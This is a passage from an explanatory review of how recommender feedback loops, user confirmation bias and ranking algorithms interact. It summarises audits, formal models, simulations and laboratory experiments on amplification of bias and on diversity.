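Finally, results from search may not carry over to feeds, which have no query to work from, and the evidence on feeds is mixed. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 18 automated Twitter accounts around the 2022 US midterm elections. The politics of the accounts these bots followed predicted the slant of their timelines better than whether the order was algorithmic or chronological, although the algorithm moved every group's timelines slightly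 to the right. The bots never liked or replied to anything, so the audit left out the behaviour that feed algorithms rely on most. The paper also cites an experiment from the 2020 election in which Facebook's ranking showed people a larger share of like-minded sources than a chronological feed did.

Whom people follow is not a purely personal choice either. Half of the automated accounts in the Twitter audit had built their networks from Twitter's own suggestions. In a related study, however, the same research group found that accounts that followed people their friends had retweeted ended up with more politically uniform networks than accounts that followed Twitter's suggestions.

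### Why comparing exposure with engagement cannot divide the blame

Suppose a user clicks on 60% of the agreeable articles they see and 20% of the disagreeable ones. If a feed shows five of each, the user clicks on three agreeable articles and one disagreeable one, so agreeable articles make up 50% of exposure and 75% of engagement. If the algorithm changes the mixture to eight agreeable articles and two disagreeable ones, those shares rise to 80% and about 92%. The gap between exposure and engagement shrinks from 25 points to about 12, even though the user's preferences haven't changed. Anyone who used the gap to measure the user's contribution would wrongly conclude that the user had become less partisan.

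If people prefer their own side at all, what they engage with will be more one-sided than what they are shown, whether the algorithm is neutral or heavily tilted. The gap between exposure and engagement therefore shows that choice matters, but not that it matters more than ranking. To weigh choice against ranking, researchers also need to compare exposure with a baseline, such as a chronological feed.

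Robertson and colleagues do have a baseline of a kind, because they compare what Democrats and Republicans saw. The small gap in exposure is good evidence that Google did not show partisans very different results. But this comparison cannot detect a slant that everyone receives. If Google put pages favouring one candidate at the top for all users, both parties would see the same results and the gap would be zero. The experiments with slanted rankings tested this kind of bias, so their findings are compatible with those of the Google study.

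Engagement, too, reflects more than users' own choices. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) combined two experiments, with 166 and 204 people, in which participants picked one article from a randomly ordered list of ten. Participants in the second experiment also saw counts of likes and shares. An article's political stance, its position in the list and those counts all helped to explain which one people picked. Some of the overall engagement that looks like choice on Google may also result from another platform's algorithm. For example, Facebook's ranking may have influenced a visit that began on Facebook. *'Strong' Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude* (Hendrix, 2022) quotes the first version of the Google study, which named "referrals from other websites or platforms" alongside people's direct visits to their preferred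 sites.

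## The view that the two biases reinforce each other

People who hold this view claim that a user's slight preference and the system's response to it strengthen each other, so two small biases can produce a large one. They do not try to divide the blame between ranking and choice. Someone who subscribed to an extremist channel because YouTube recommended it fits this view better than either of the other two views.

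The view also needs more evidence, because every step of the cycle has to work and the effect has to be large enough to matter when it returns to the start.

### The links in the chain

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, argued that researchers define filter bubbles and rabbit holes in so many ways that their results cannot be compared. They proposed instead to measure what users engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, and then test how each affects the next. In the cycle they proposed to test, a user engages more with some kinds of content, and the recommender learns to show more of them. This changes the user's beliefs or preferences, which makes the user more selective the next time.

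When Stray and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2023, they found some support for every link. The effect of engagement on exposure was the easiest to show. Recommender systems are designed to respond to interest, and they recommended more of the same kind of video to bots that had watched only one kind. Bots have more rigid habits than people, however, so they can overstate the effect. Exposure had mostly small effects on what people thought. For example, political advertising barely changed votes, and long hours of Fox News changed them modestly. The effect of people's views on their engagement was also weak on average. People sought out information they agreed with more than they avoided information they disagreed with, and visitors to white-supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to read the New York Times in the same month.

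These findings come from different studies with different measures, so together they do not show that a loop exists. Even if one does, its effect may be small. Suppose something shifts a person's opinion by one point, and each of three links in the loop passes on half of the change it receives. An eighth of a point comes back after one trip round the loop and a sixty-fourth after two, so the total shift approaches 1.14 points. If half of each change came back, the total would approach 2 points. If all of it or more came back, the total would keep growing unless something outside the loop stopped it. Stray and colleagues expect some limit in practice, because people have limited time to scroll and also listen to friends and family.

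They sketched a full test for a video platform suspected of promoting violent extremism. Researchers would rate every video for extremity and run three experiments on the same platform, each lasting perhaps six months. In the first, a browser extension would secretly engage with extreme videos to see how the recommendations changed. In the second, researchers would change how extreme the feed was and survey users' sympathy for violence before and after. In the third, they would check whether users whose sympathy had changed also chose different videos. For ethical reasons, the altered feed should perhaps only be milder than the normal one.

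### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how amplification can arise. Suppose a user clicks on 60% of the items they see that favour side A and 40% of those that favour side B. The first feed has 50 items of each kind, so the user clicks on 30 for A and 20 for B. If the system sets A's share of each new feed equal to A's share of the clicks on the previous one, A gets 60% of the second feed. With 100 items in that feed, the user clicks on 36 for A and 16 for B, and A's share of the third feed rises to 69%.

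Each round multiplies the ratio of A items to B items by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. A's share rises from 50% to 60%, 69%, 77%, 84% and, after five rounds, 88%. It keeps climbing towards 100%, although the user's preference has not changed. The amplification comes from using raw clicks, which include the extra clicks A gets only because it is shown more often.

As with position bias, the remedy is to correct for exposure, here by dividing clicks by showings. In the second round, A gets 36 clicks from 60 showings and B gets 16 from 40. The click rates are still 60% and 40%, so A's share of the feed stays at 60%, which reflects the user's preference for A without amplifying it.

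Alternatively, the system can keep using raw clicks but always split a fifth of the feed evenly. The same counting error raises A's share, but the even split stops it from reaching 100%, and it settles near 76%.

The user can change too. After each round, their click rate for A moves a tenth of the way towards A's share of the feed they have just seen, and their click rate for B becomes 100% minus the rate for A. The table gives the share of A at which each feed eventually settles. When the user changes, their click rate for A settles at the same percentage as A's share of the feed.

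| How the system fills the next feed | User stays the same | User drifts |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to raw clicks | 100% | 100% |
| In proportion to clicks divided by showings | 60% | 59% |
| Raw clicks, with a fifth split evenly | 76% | 89% |

With raw clicks, drift makes almost no difference to the feed at first. After five rounds, A's share is still 88%, and the user's click rate for A has risen only to 64%. The click rate reaches 77% after ten rounds, so a study that stopped after five would show a changed feed and a nearly unchanged user. In the last row, drift raises the result from 76% to 89%, because a feed that is more one-sided than the user shifts the user toward A, which makes the user's clicks more one-sided as well.

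When the system corrects for how often it has shown each side, the user's drift does not amplify the bias. The feed matches the user's preference while the user drifts towards the feed, and the two meet at 59% A. This is slightly below the user's starting point because the first feed was evenly split and pulled the user towards the middle. But the correction prevents amplification only if the system also fills the feed in proportion to the corrected rates. If it gave the whole feed to the side with the higher rate, the feed would become 100% A in one step, even without any counting error, and a drifting user would follow.

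De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) use this kind of winner-takes-all loop in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and the system shows content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Each item moves the user's opinion part of the way towards that item's value. Two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 therefore end up at opposite extremes.

### When interest runs away

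In the worked example, the user drifts according to a convenient rule. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked which kinds of user would run to an extreme. They write μₜ for a user's interest in an item, or a category of items, after t steps. It is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. Interest is "weakly degenerate" if it strays without limit from its starting value μ₀, even if it keeps returning, and "strongly degenerate" if it leaves for good:

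weak: lim sup |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞

strong: lim |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞

In the simplest case, the system keeps showing the same item and interest follows a linear rule:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Here b is a constant drift, and k measures how much present interest affects the next change. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially unless it starts at that value, and if k is below −2, it swings back and forth more and more widely. With b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, a k of 0.1 raises interest to 2.6 after ten showings, while a k of −0.1 lowers it to 0.35. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people grow to like something more or tire of it as they see more of it.

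Two theorems extend this to users who behave partly at random. Leaving aside a technical condition on continuity, interest is weakly degenerate with probability 1 if there is some threshold such that interest at or above it always has a chance of rising, and interest at or below it always has a chance of falling. It is strongly degenerate if, in addition, no step exceeds some maximum size, and interest that is already very high rises on average by more than some fixed amount, while interest that is already very low falls on average by more than that amount.

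Jiang and colleagues call these conditions mild, and those for weak degeneracy are mild enough to require no reinforcement. An interest that goes up or down by one with each coin toss satisfies them. Strong degeneracy does require reinforcement, but the theorem cannot establish whether real people's interests behave that way. The researchers acknowledge that interest cannot be observed directly and that any test would need a good proxy for it.

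In this theory, the user's own tendencies determine whether interest goes to an extreme, and the system can only change how fast this happens, unless it stops showing the item. To compare speeds, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at a time, and whose interest in an item changed according to whether they clicked on it. Random selection drove interest to extremes most slowly. Two standard learning algorithms were faster, and a system that knew the user's interests perfectly and always showed the top five items was the fastest, so more accurate prediction made the loop stronger.

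### An opinion that shifts but settles

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled confirmation bias directly. A news site shows a user one article at a time, either for some position (+1) or against it (−1). The user's opinion o lies between −1 and 1 and changes with every article:

o(t+1) = α·o₀ + β·o(t) + γ·p(t)

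The starting opinion o₀ acts as a permanent prejudice, o(t) is the present opinion and p(t) is the position of the article just shown. The non-negative weights α, β and γ add up to 1 and set the pull of the prejudice, the present opinion and the new article, respectively. The user clicks with probability ½ + ½·o·p, so someone with an opinion of 0.6 clicks on 80% of favourable articles and 20% of opposing ones. The site calculates the click rate for each position, then shows the position with the higher rate with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε.

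This site already divides clicks by showings. Amplification arises because it shows the leading position nearly all the time, however small the lead, to a user whose opinion follows. The average opinion then approaches

(α·o₀ ± γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

with a plus sign if favourable articles come to dominate and a minus sign if opposing ones do. Opinion does not run away as it can in the model by Jiang and colleagues. The prejudice keeps pulling it back, so it settles at a compromise between the prejudice and the feed.

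If α and γ are both 0.15, ε is 0.05 and the site chooses articles at random, a user with a mildly favourable prejudice of 0.30 would have an average opinion of 0.15. With personalisation, the user's opinion settles at 0.60 or −0.30, depending on which position gets ahead. The loop can therefore turn a mild supporter into an opponent, because it strengthens whichever position happens to lead in the site's early data, which may not be the one the user favoured at first.

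Rossi and colleagues also worked out which users this can happen to. A mostly favourable feed can last only if the user's prejudice, o₀, is greater than −(γ/α)(1 − 2ε), and a mostly opposing feed only if o₀ is less than (γ/α)(1 − 2ε). With α at 0.2, γ at 0.1 and ε at 0.05, the boundaries are −0.45 and 0.45. Users with stronger prejudices in either direction end up with a feed that agrees with them, while users in between can end up with either kind. The researchers derived these conditions from the model's average behaviour, and their simulations matched them closely.

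A survey can miss such changes. If one user moves from 0.30 to −0.30 and another moves the opposite way, the overall distribution of opinion stays the same. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023), which builds on this model, found large effects on individuals but no change in the overall distribution. Opinion polls that find no growth in polarisation are therefore weak evidence against the loop.

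In their model, Rossi and colleagues deliberately give every article equal influence on a user's opinion, even if the user sees only the headline and does not click. Confirmation bias can therefore affect opinion only through the clicks that the site learns from. They argue that the bias would be stronger if only the articles people read could influence them.

The feedback loop holds for users who click on whatever they agree with, but people can also notice that their opinions are changing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models "reactive" users, who click less often each time their opinion has strayed too far from where it began. Recommendations directly influence only those who click. If the recommendations and the opinions of a reactive user's contacts are far enough from the user's starting point, the user's clicking rate falls to zero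 and the direct influence ends. The user then loses whatever they enjoyed about the content, and friends who keep clicking can still pass on its influence. It is doubtful that people monitor their own opinions this carefully, but the model shows that the loop depends on them not doing so.

All these models except the last treat a click as a sign of agreement or interest, so they do not cover a loop driven by angry replies like those on X. Such a loop might push opinions in a different direction.

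### Damping the loop, and what it costs

Engineers have two main ways to weaken the loop. Exploration means showing some items for reasons other than their predicted appeal, as with the evenly split fifth in the worked example. Exposure correction means adjusting the click data for how often the system showed each item.

Both changes reduce clicks. In the worked example with an unchanging user, the raw-click feed eventually gets 60 clicks per 100 items because it shows only A. The feed with an evenly split fifth gets about 55, and the corrected feed gets 52. A company that earns money from clicks would therefore lose money by correcting what looks like a statistical error.

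The formulas from Rossi and colleagues give a similar trade-off. If a user has no prejudice and α equals γ, setting ε to 0.05 shifts the user's opinion by 0.45, and the user clicks on 70% of articles, compared with 50% under random selection. Raising ε to 0.2 reduces the shift by a third, to 0.30, but lowers the click rate to 59%, which loses more than half of the clicks gained over random selection.

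Exploration can also make interests become extreme faster. This happened when Jiang and colleagues added a little randomness to the system that knew the user's interests perfectly, because the random showings uncovered items that reinforced interest more strongly than the ones the system was already showing. Larger amounts of randomness slowed this down again.

They found that adding new items was more reliable, provided the system also explores continuously. A system with a fixed collection must keep showing at least one item indefinitely, but it can limit how many times it shows each item if the collection keeps growing in proportion to time. A news site publishes new articles every day, but if a reader is interested in a theme such as immigration, each new article on it counts as showing the same item again.

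Exposure correction has a different weakness, because it needs enough showings to produce a reliable estimate. Suppose only two of 100 items shown favour B. At a click rate of 40%, there is a 36% chance that the user clicks on neither, and the system would then estimate B's appeal as zero. If it stopped showing B, it would never collect the data to correct the mistake. Correction therefore works best with some exploration. With too little, the system's data may appear to confirm its error.

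De Pasquale and colleagues recommend guaranteeing each viewpoint a minimum amount of exposure instead of adding random items. For each viewpoint, the system adds up the chances that the user will look at the list positions holding its items, and the total must reach a set level. Within that limit, the system can choose the opposing items that suit the user best in other ways, such as an article about the user's own town. This loses fewer clicks than random selection, but someone has to decide which viewpoints count and how much exposure each deserves.

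### The loop through producers

The discussion so far has treated the collection of items as fixed or as growing independently of the ranking. But people who write posts and headlines can see which ones do well. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published that November, that writers learn what spreads when feeds rank by engagement, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. On this argument, a feed could do serious harm without changing its readers' minds.

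This loop is also hard to detect in experiments that change some users' feeds but not others', because both groups draw on the same supply of posts. The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks the effect of audiences on producers is by far the largest effect of social media, and that experiments on individual users measure the wrong thing.

The best measurement comes from newspaper headlines. Shen (*Platforms as Editors*, 2025) matched the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven major American newspapers between 2017 and 2024, and measured their slant by comparing their wording with phrases used in Congress. The online headlines were more slanted and more negative than the print ones. They leaned further left at most of the papers and further right at The Wall Street Journal. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to reduce political content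 in feeds. The slant of online headlines then moved closer to that of print, but the difference in emotional tone stayed the same.

The comparison with print strengthens this study because a change in the news itself should affect both headlines, but the study still depends on the timing of a single announcement. Shen also built a model of readers, the platform and newspapers, in which readers prefer slanted posts and Facebook's ranking roughly triples the reward for slant. According to the model, removing the algorithm's extra weight on slant would eliminate about 90% of the gap in slant between online and print headlines. That figure excludes any slant the two versions share, and it depends on the assumption that newspapers choose their online slant to get recommended.

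Ranking can also change supply by driving producers away. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 users, one group of 10 and three creators. Both large groups like the first creator best, the small group likes the second best, and nobody much likes the third. If the platform predicts these tastes accurately and shows each group its favourite, the second creator gets 10 of every 210 showings, or less than 5%. Creators in the example tend to leave when they get less than 10%, and once the second has gone, the value the small group gets from the platform falls from 0.9 to 0.2, even though nobody's taste has changed.

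Guaranteeing every creator a share would keep the second creator, but it would also force the unpopular third creator on everyone. The platform could instead base each guarantee on how many users value the creator's work. That would keep the second creator without promoting the third, but if only the third expressed some viewpoint, that viewpoint would disappear.

In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio use an economic model of user behaviour and ranking, and likewise find that giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. The feedback loop in their model works by changing how visible posts are, so it can occur even if producers don't change what they write.

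### Whether the filter is part of the user's bias

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues in *Supersizing Confirmation Bias* that a user and an algorithm can be so closely connected that the algorithm's filtering is literally part of the user's confirmation bias. Peters builds on the hypothesis of extended cognition, which is that mental processes can include things outside the skull, such as a notebook that a person with a poor memory always carries.

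The Cardiff University blog post *Extended confirmation bias* (2022) makes the case with an imaginary student, Nigel, who supports Brexit and wonders whether it will benefit British universities. YouTube has inferred his politics from his browsing, so it offers him videos that fit them and leaves out others. If Nigel's brain did this sorting, everyone would call it confirmation bias. The post concludes that the same sorting should count as his bias when an algorithm does part of it.

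According to the post, Nigel's clicks partly shape YouTube's recommendations, which in turn partly shape his clicks. The skew therefore belongs to the whole system, and nobody can cleanly separate causes from effects within it. This is a response to the obvious objection that YouTube is outside Nigel and merely affects him.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa call this kind of inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. A mathematician doing a sum on paper is closely coupled to a pencil, but that does not make the pencil part of the mathematician's thinking. Similarly, Nigel's bias and YouTube's filter could reinforce each other without being one thing.

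The models in this section support the objection. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the user and the site influence each other at every step, but each has its own equation, and setting ε to 0.5 shows what the user's opinion would be without personalisation. The two contributions therefore remain distinct, even though mutual influence makes them hard to separate in ordinary data. The argument from Nigel's brain is harder to dismiss because it depends on what the filter does, not on how closely it is connected to him. But the filter also does things that Nigel's bias does not, such as learning from other people's clicks and serving the company's interest in advertising.

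The Cardiff University post suggests that if the filter is part of a user's mind, the law might treat a company that alters it without consent as committing something like personal assault. That would apply to any such alteration, including one that added opposing views to a one-sided feed.

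## Whether feedback loops amplify bias in simulations and laboratory studies

Most formal models of the feedback loop follow one user at a time through a small set of content. Computer simulations add hundreds or thousands of users, large catalogues and the kinds of algorithm that companies use, and a few laboratory experiments replace the simulated users with real people. Both methods have produced amplification, but studies differ in what is amplified, and some of the amplification comes from assumptions about users that would produce it under any recommender.

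### A system that learns from its own influence

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items arrive in each round, and every user picks one item they have not picked before. Users know on average 98% of how much they would enjoy an item, and they choose the item with the highest value of

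n^(−0.8) × known enjoyment

where n is the item's position in the recommended list. An item in tenth place therefore has to promise about 6.3 times as much enjoyment as the item in first place.

The researchers compared six recommenders. Four used one method each: overall popularity, item attributes, the choices of the user's friends, or matrix factorisation, a standard method that infers hidden tastes from past choices. The other two were for comparison. One ranked items at random, and the "ideal" one used each user's true enjoyment. The researchers measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two users with 50 items each and 10 in common score 10 ÷ 90, or 0.11.

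When the researchers trained each recommender only once, after round 50, similar users at first became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, but the difference faded over the next 50 rounds. When they retrained it in every round for 90 rounds, all the recommenders except the random one made similar users more alike than ideal recommendations would have. This difference kept growing, without a matching gain in enjoyment. The users who enjoyed their items least were generally those whose choices had moved closest to another user's.

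Since tastes were fixed, the growth must come from the system treating choices it had influenced as evidence of taste. The comparison is imperfect because the retrained systems also started with less data, 10 rounds instead of 50. Random pairs of users also became more alike, which does not look like a community splitting into opposed camps. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data could both raise enjoyment and reduce the excess similarity.

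### The diversity paradox

Some studies find that recommendations increase the variety of what each person consumes but reduce the variety consumed across the whole group. Suppose four people each buy two products that nobody else buys, so eight products sell. A recommender then shows everyone the same four products, and they all switch to those. Each person now buys four products, but only four different products sell in total.

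*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a simulation based on the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. For 24 months, the simulated customers bought as often as the real ones had, while seven recommenders retrained every month. Customers picked from the recommender's top 20 with a set probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently.

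The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when they are concentrated on a few items. Compared with no adoption, full adoption lowered the average customer's coefficient by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, meaning that individual purchases became more diverse. Across all customers, however, diversity fell for most recommenders, by up to 28%. The worst case was LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular categories and raised the overlap between customers by 110%. NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven recommenders, left collective diversity roughly unchanged and reduced the overlap by 33%, so accurate prediction does not necessarily reduce collective diversity.

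The individual figure covers only the categories a customer has bought from at least once. Someone who splits ten purchases evenly between two categories scores 0, while someone who buys six times from one category and once from each of four others scores 0.4. The second customer counts as less diverse despite having bought from more categories. A fall in the coefficient may therefore mean that customers spread their purchases more evenly without trying anything new.

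The same group (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues) returned to the question in February 2026 with *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, which tracked each simulation month by month instead of looking only at the end. The simulations used data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners from the music site Last.fm, with eight recommenders. Individual diversity fell over time in both datasets. Higher adoption gave users a more diverse starting point, but the decline afterwards was similar. A comparison at the end can miss this decline. If the coefficient, which rises as diversity falls, goes from 0.2 to 0.4 in one group and from 0.3 to 0.5 in a group that uses recommendations less, the final values suggest that recommendations increase diversity, even though both groups have become less diverse.

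The researchers attribute the decline to the feedback loop. However, they report it at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. A recommender cannot narrow the choices of people who ignore it, so much of the decline probably comes from the simulated users' own habits. Some of it may also come from how the coefficient is calculated, since a customer who has bought five things once each has a coefficient of 0, and the first repeat purchase raises it.

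Collective concentration is better evidence against the recommenders, because it depended on adoption. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the collective coefficient on the Amazon data was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm the differences were small. Concentration grew more and more slowly in both datasets, which suggests that the feedback loop settles.

### Confirmation bias in the user and in the filter

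None of these simulated users had confirmation bias. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, added it as an adjustable setting, β. They score the match between a user and an item, m, from −1 to 1. Leaving aside a separate setting for general leniency, the user reacts positively with probability

(1 + m)^β / [(1 + m)^β + (1 − m)^β]

and negatively otherwise. For an item with a match of 0.5, the chance of a positive reaction is 50% if β is 0, 75% if it is 1, 90% if it is 2 and over 99% if it is 5. Each reaction moves the user's recorded interests towards or away from the item's category, and the next recommendations follow those interests.

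The researchers ran the model on artificial data and on data from two product-review sites, Ciao (7,375 users) and Epinions (22,164 users). On Ciao, recommendations covered fewer categories over successive rounds. Stronger confirmation bias narrowed them further and increased polarisation, which the researchers measured by how much the distances between pairs of users varied. Polarisation was highest at moderate levels of personalisation and slightly lower at very high levels.

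Tang and colleagues also offer a proof that users inevitably become more alike, under certain conditions. The proof switches off leniency and the influence of friends. In the equation that remains, each round multiplies a user's interest in a category by

1 + ηβs

where η is the speed at which interests change and s is the category's share of all items. Suppose books make up 10% of the catalogue and electronics 50%, and ηβ is 0.1. A user who starts with an interest of 0.8 in books and 0.6 in electronics has interests of about 2.2 and 79 after 100 rounds. The biggest category wins, whatever the user liked best at first.

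The setting for personalisation does not appear in this equation, so users would converge in the same way if the system picked items at random. The multiplier is also never below 1, so nobody's interest can fade through boredom. The convergence in the proof therefore follows from confirmation bias and an unequal catalogue, and the proof is not evidence that the recommender causes it.

Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, described something like confirmation bias in algorithms. They adapted a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In their version, called iterated learning, an algorithm forms a hypothesis about what a user likes, uses it to select items and learns from the user's response. If the algorithm shows only items it expects the user to like, it can correct its mistakes about those items but not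 about the ones it rejected. Psychologists have observed people testing their beliefs in the same one-sided way. Nasraoui and Shafto call the items that a user is very unlikely to see a "blind spot".

Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020), in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, tested the idea in simulations of 200 rounds, each repeated 40 times. They recruited no participants. The "human" responses came from artificial data or from existing ratings by eight very active users of the film site MovieLens. A filter that showed the items with the highest predicted relevance enlarged the blind spot, while random selection generally had a much weaker effect. The filter's blind spot contained 4% of the relevant items in the artificial data and 75% in the film data, a difference that reflects the datasets more than the behaviour of any typical platform.

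In one comparison, the researchers made the simulated user ten times as likely to respond to a liked item as to a disliked one. Under random selection, this changed what the algorithm learned by 1.28 standard deviations. Under the filter, it made little difference. The filter was already choosing items it predicted the user would like, so the user's bias overlapped with the system's instead of amplifying it.

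### What the simulated users can do

The simulations differ in their data and algorithms, but the largest differences are in how users behave.

| Study | Users | How users respond | Recommenders | Rounds | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | 100 artificial | Pick one new item by enjoyment and position; tastes fixed | 6 | 100 | Similar users choose more of the same items |
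| Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) | 2,191 from Amazon | Follow recommendations at a set rate, otherwise favour popular and familiar items | 7 | 24 | Individual purchases more even, collective purchases mostly more concentrated |
| Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) | 1,021 from Amazon, 366 from Last.fm | As in 2025 | 8 | 24 | Individual diversity falls over time |
| Tang and colleagues | 7,375 from Ciao, 22,164 from Epinions, 1,000 artificial | React to every item shown; interests change | 1, adjustable | Up to 1,000 | Fewer categories, more polarisation |
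| Sun and colleagues | Artificial, and 8 from MovieLens | Label an item at a set rate; tastes fixed | 3 selection rules | 200 | More liked items hidden |

In both Amazon simulations, a customer who ignores the recommender chooses from a list in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are the customer's own most frequent purchases and 20% are unfamiliar. The customer then picks by a "utility" that depends on an item's popularity, a small bonus for rare items and random noise. Popularity has more weight for customers whose past purchases are more uneven. The formula has no term for how well an item suits the customer, so personal taste enters only through the list of past purchases. Popular items therefore tend to become more popular even without a recommender.

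Another setting, the temperature, determines how strictly customers follow these utilities. If one item has a utility of 2 and another has 1, a customer picks the better one 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.25, 73% at 1 and 56% at 4. The logs of three such customers would show an almost exclusive habit, a clear preference and barely any preference, respectively. A recommender would learn something quite different from each log, even though all three customers value the items identically. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a finding by Zeng and colleagues that the choice of behavioural model significantly changes what simulations predict about diversity.

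### A small bias passed from people to an AI and back

Experiments with real people don't need an assumed choice rule. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The bias was mostly in the first block of trials, when they gave that answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% afterwards.

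The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new sets, it classified 65.3% as sad. This happened because the answers were noisy, with people right only 63% of the time. If the faces gave no information about the labels and 53% of the labels were "sad", a network would be right most often by always answering "sad". A network trained on random labels with a 3-point bias did answer "sad" every time. When the same bias was added to correct labels, the network trained on them kept it at 3 points.

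Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets of faces, giving their own answer to each before seeing the network's and having the chance to change theirs. When the network disagreed, they switched 33% of the time. More importantly, they learned the network's bias and applied it to new faces before seeing its answer. Among these first answers, "more sad" rose from 49.9% in the practice trials to an average of 56.3% during the interaction, an effect of 0.84 standard deviations, and reached 61.4% in the last block.

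The bias did not grow when people took the network's place. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more often than the first group. People who saw these answers did not become significantly more biased, saying "more sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% during practice.

Both the network's answers and the AI label contributed to the bias. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network's answers as another person's, the bias reached only 55.3% by the last block. When they presented human answers as an AI's, it reached 54.6%, although the same answers had caused no detectable bias when labelled as human.

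The first group had a bias of 3.1 points, and the last group had an average bias of 6.3. Such an increase is the condition for runaway growth, but the researchers made only one pass and did not retrain the network on the last group's answers. The experiment therefore demonstrates the individual steps of a feedback loop, but its long-run behaviour remains unknown.

In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. One algorithm overstated the figure by 25 percentage points. After 30 trials with it, people's own estimates were about 2 points higher than before, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. In a follow-up with 50 people and five blocks of trials, people's bias reached 5 points. People absorbed between a twelfth and a fifth of the algorithm's error, a much weaker influence than in the task with faces. An accurate algorithm improved people's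 estimates by a comparable amount, and people were more aware of its influence than of the biased algorithm's.

The third experiment had 100 participants and used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants had to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces. Those who saw the generated pictures chose the white man 32.4% of the time beforehand and 38.2% afterwards. Among those who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes was 0.46 standard deviations. The experiment tested only the system's effect on people, because nothing the participants did went back into the image generator.

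### From simulated users to live platforms

Real users can get bored, close the app, ask a friend or read something elsewhere, which most simulated users cannot do. In the Amazon simulations, customers buy as many items each day as the real ones did, so nobody can leave because the recommendations have become dull. Chaney and colleagues mix new items into every list to represent what people find outside the recommender, but the amount does not depend on how satisfied the user is. Real users' freedom to leave or look elsewhere would probably weaken a feedback loop. But a platform that lost its bored users would also lose their click data, and the system would go on learning from those who stayed.

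The laboratory judgements are very different from political beliefs. Participants had no prior commitment to an answer about 12 faces seen for half a second, and they had little information besides the network's answer. Someone with a settled view on immigration has reasons for it and friends who share it, so the effects on that person could be much smaller. Glickman and Sharot also did not test whether the effects they found last. However, people use feeds for years, and in these experiments the bias grew with exposure.

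The shopping results have some support outside simulations. According to Barlacchi and colleagues, Lee and Hosanagar ran a field experiment on a retail site and also found that recommendations made individual purchases more diverse and collective purchases less diverse. There is little evidence from real platforms for most other claims about feedback loops. The review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy for bias over repeated retraining or on live users. More than half of the 24 measured only performance, such as click rates, and this was especially common in the live tests.

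Ordinary logs would not settle the question. Chaney and colleagues warn that tests on old logs favour the new recommender most similar to the one in use when the logs were recorded. They urge companies to at least record details of the recommender alongside users' actions. A direct test would also need a record of everything each user saw, a few randomly chosen items in every feed, and regular surveys of what users believe and where else they get their information.

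To test whether a feedback loop amplifies bias, a platform could randomly divide its users into two large groups, each with its own model. Both models would retrain on the same schedule, one on raw clicks and the other on clicks corrected for exposure. The groups need separate models because a single model trained on everyone's clicks would carry bias learned from one group into the other's feeds. If the loop amplifies bias, the difference between the two groups' feeds should widen with each retraining. If the loop also affects users' beliefs, the groups' survey answers should begin to diverge too. A difference that appears after the first retraining and then stays the same size would point to a one-off distortion.

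## What happens when people search with a view already in mind

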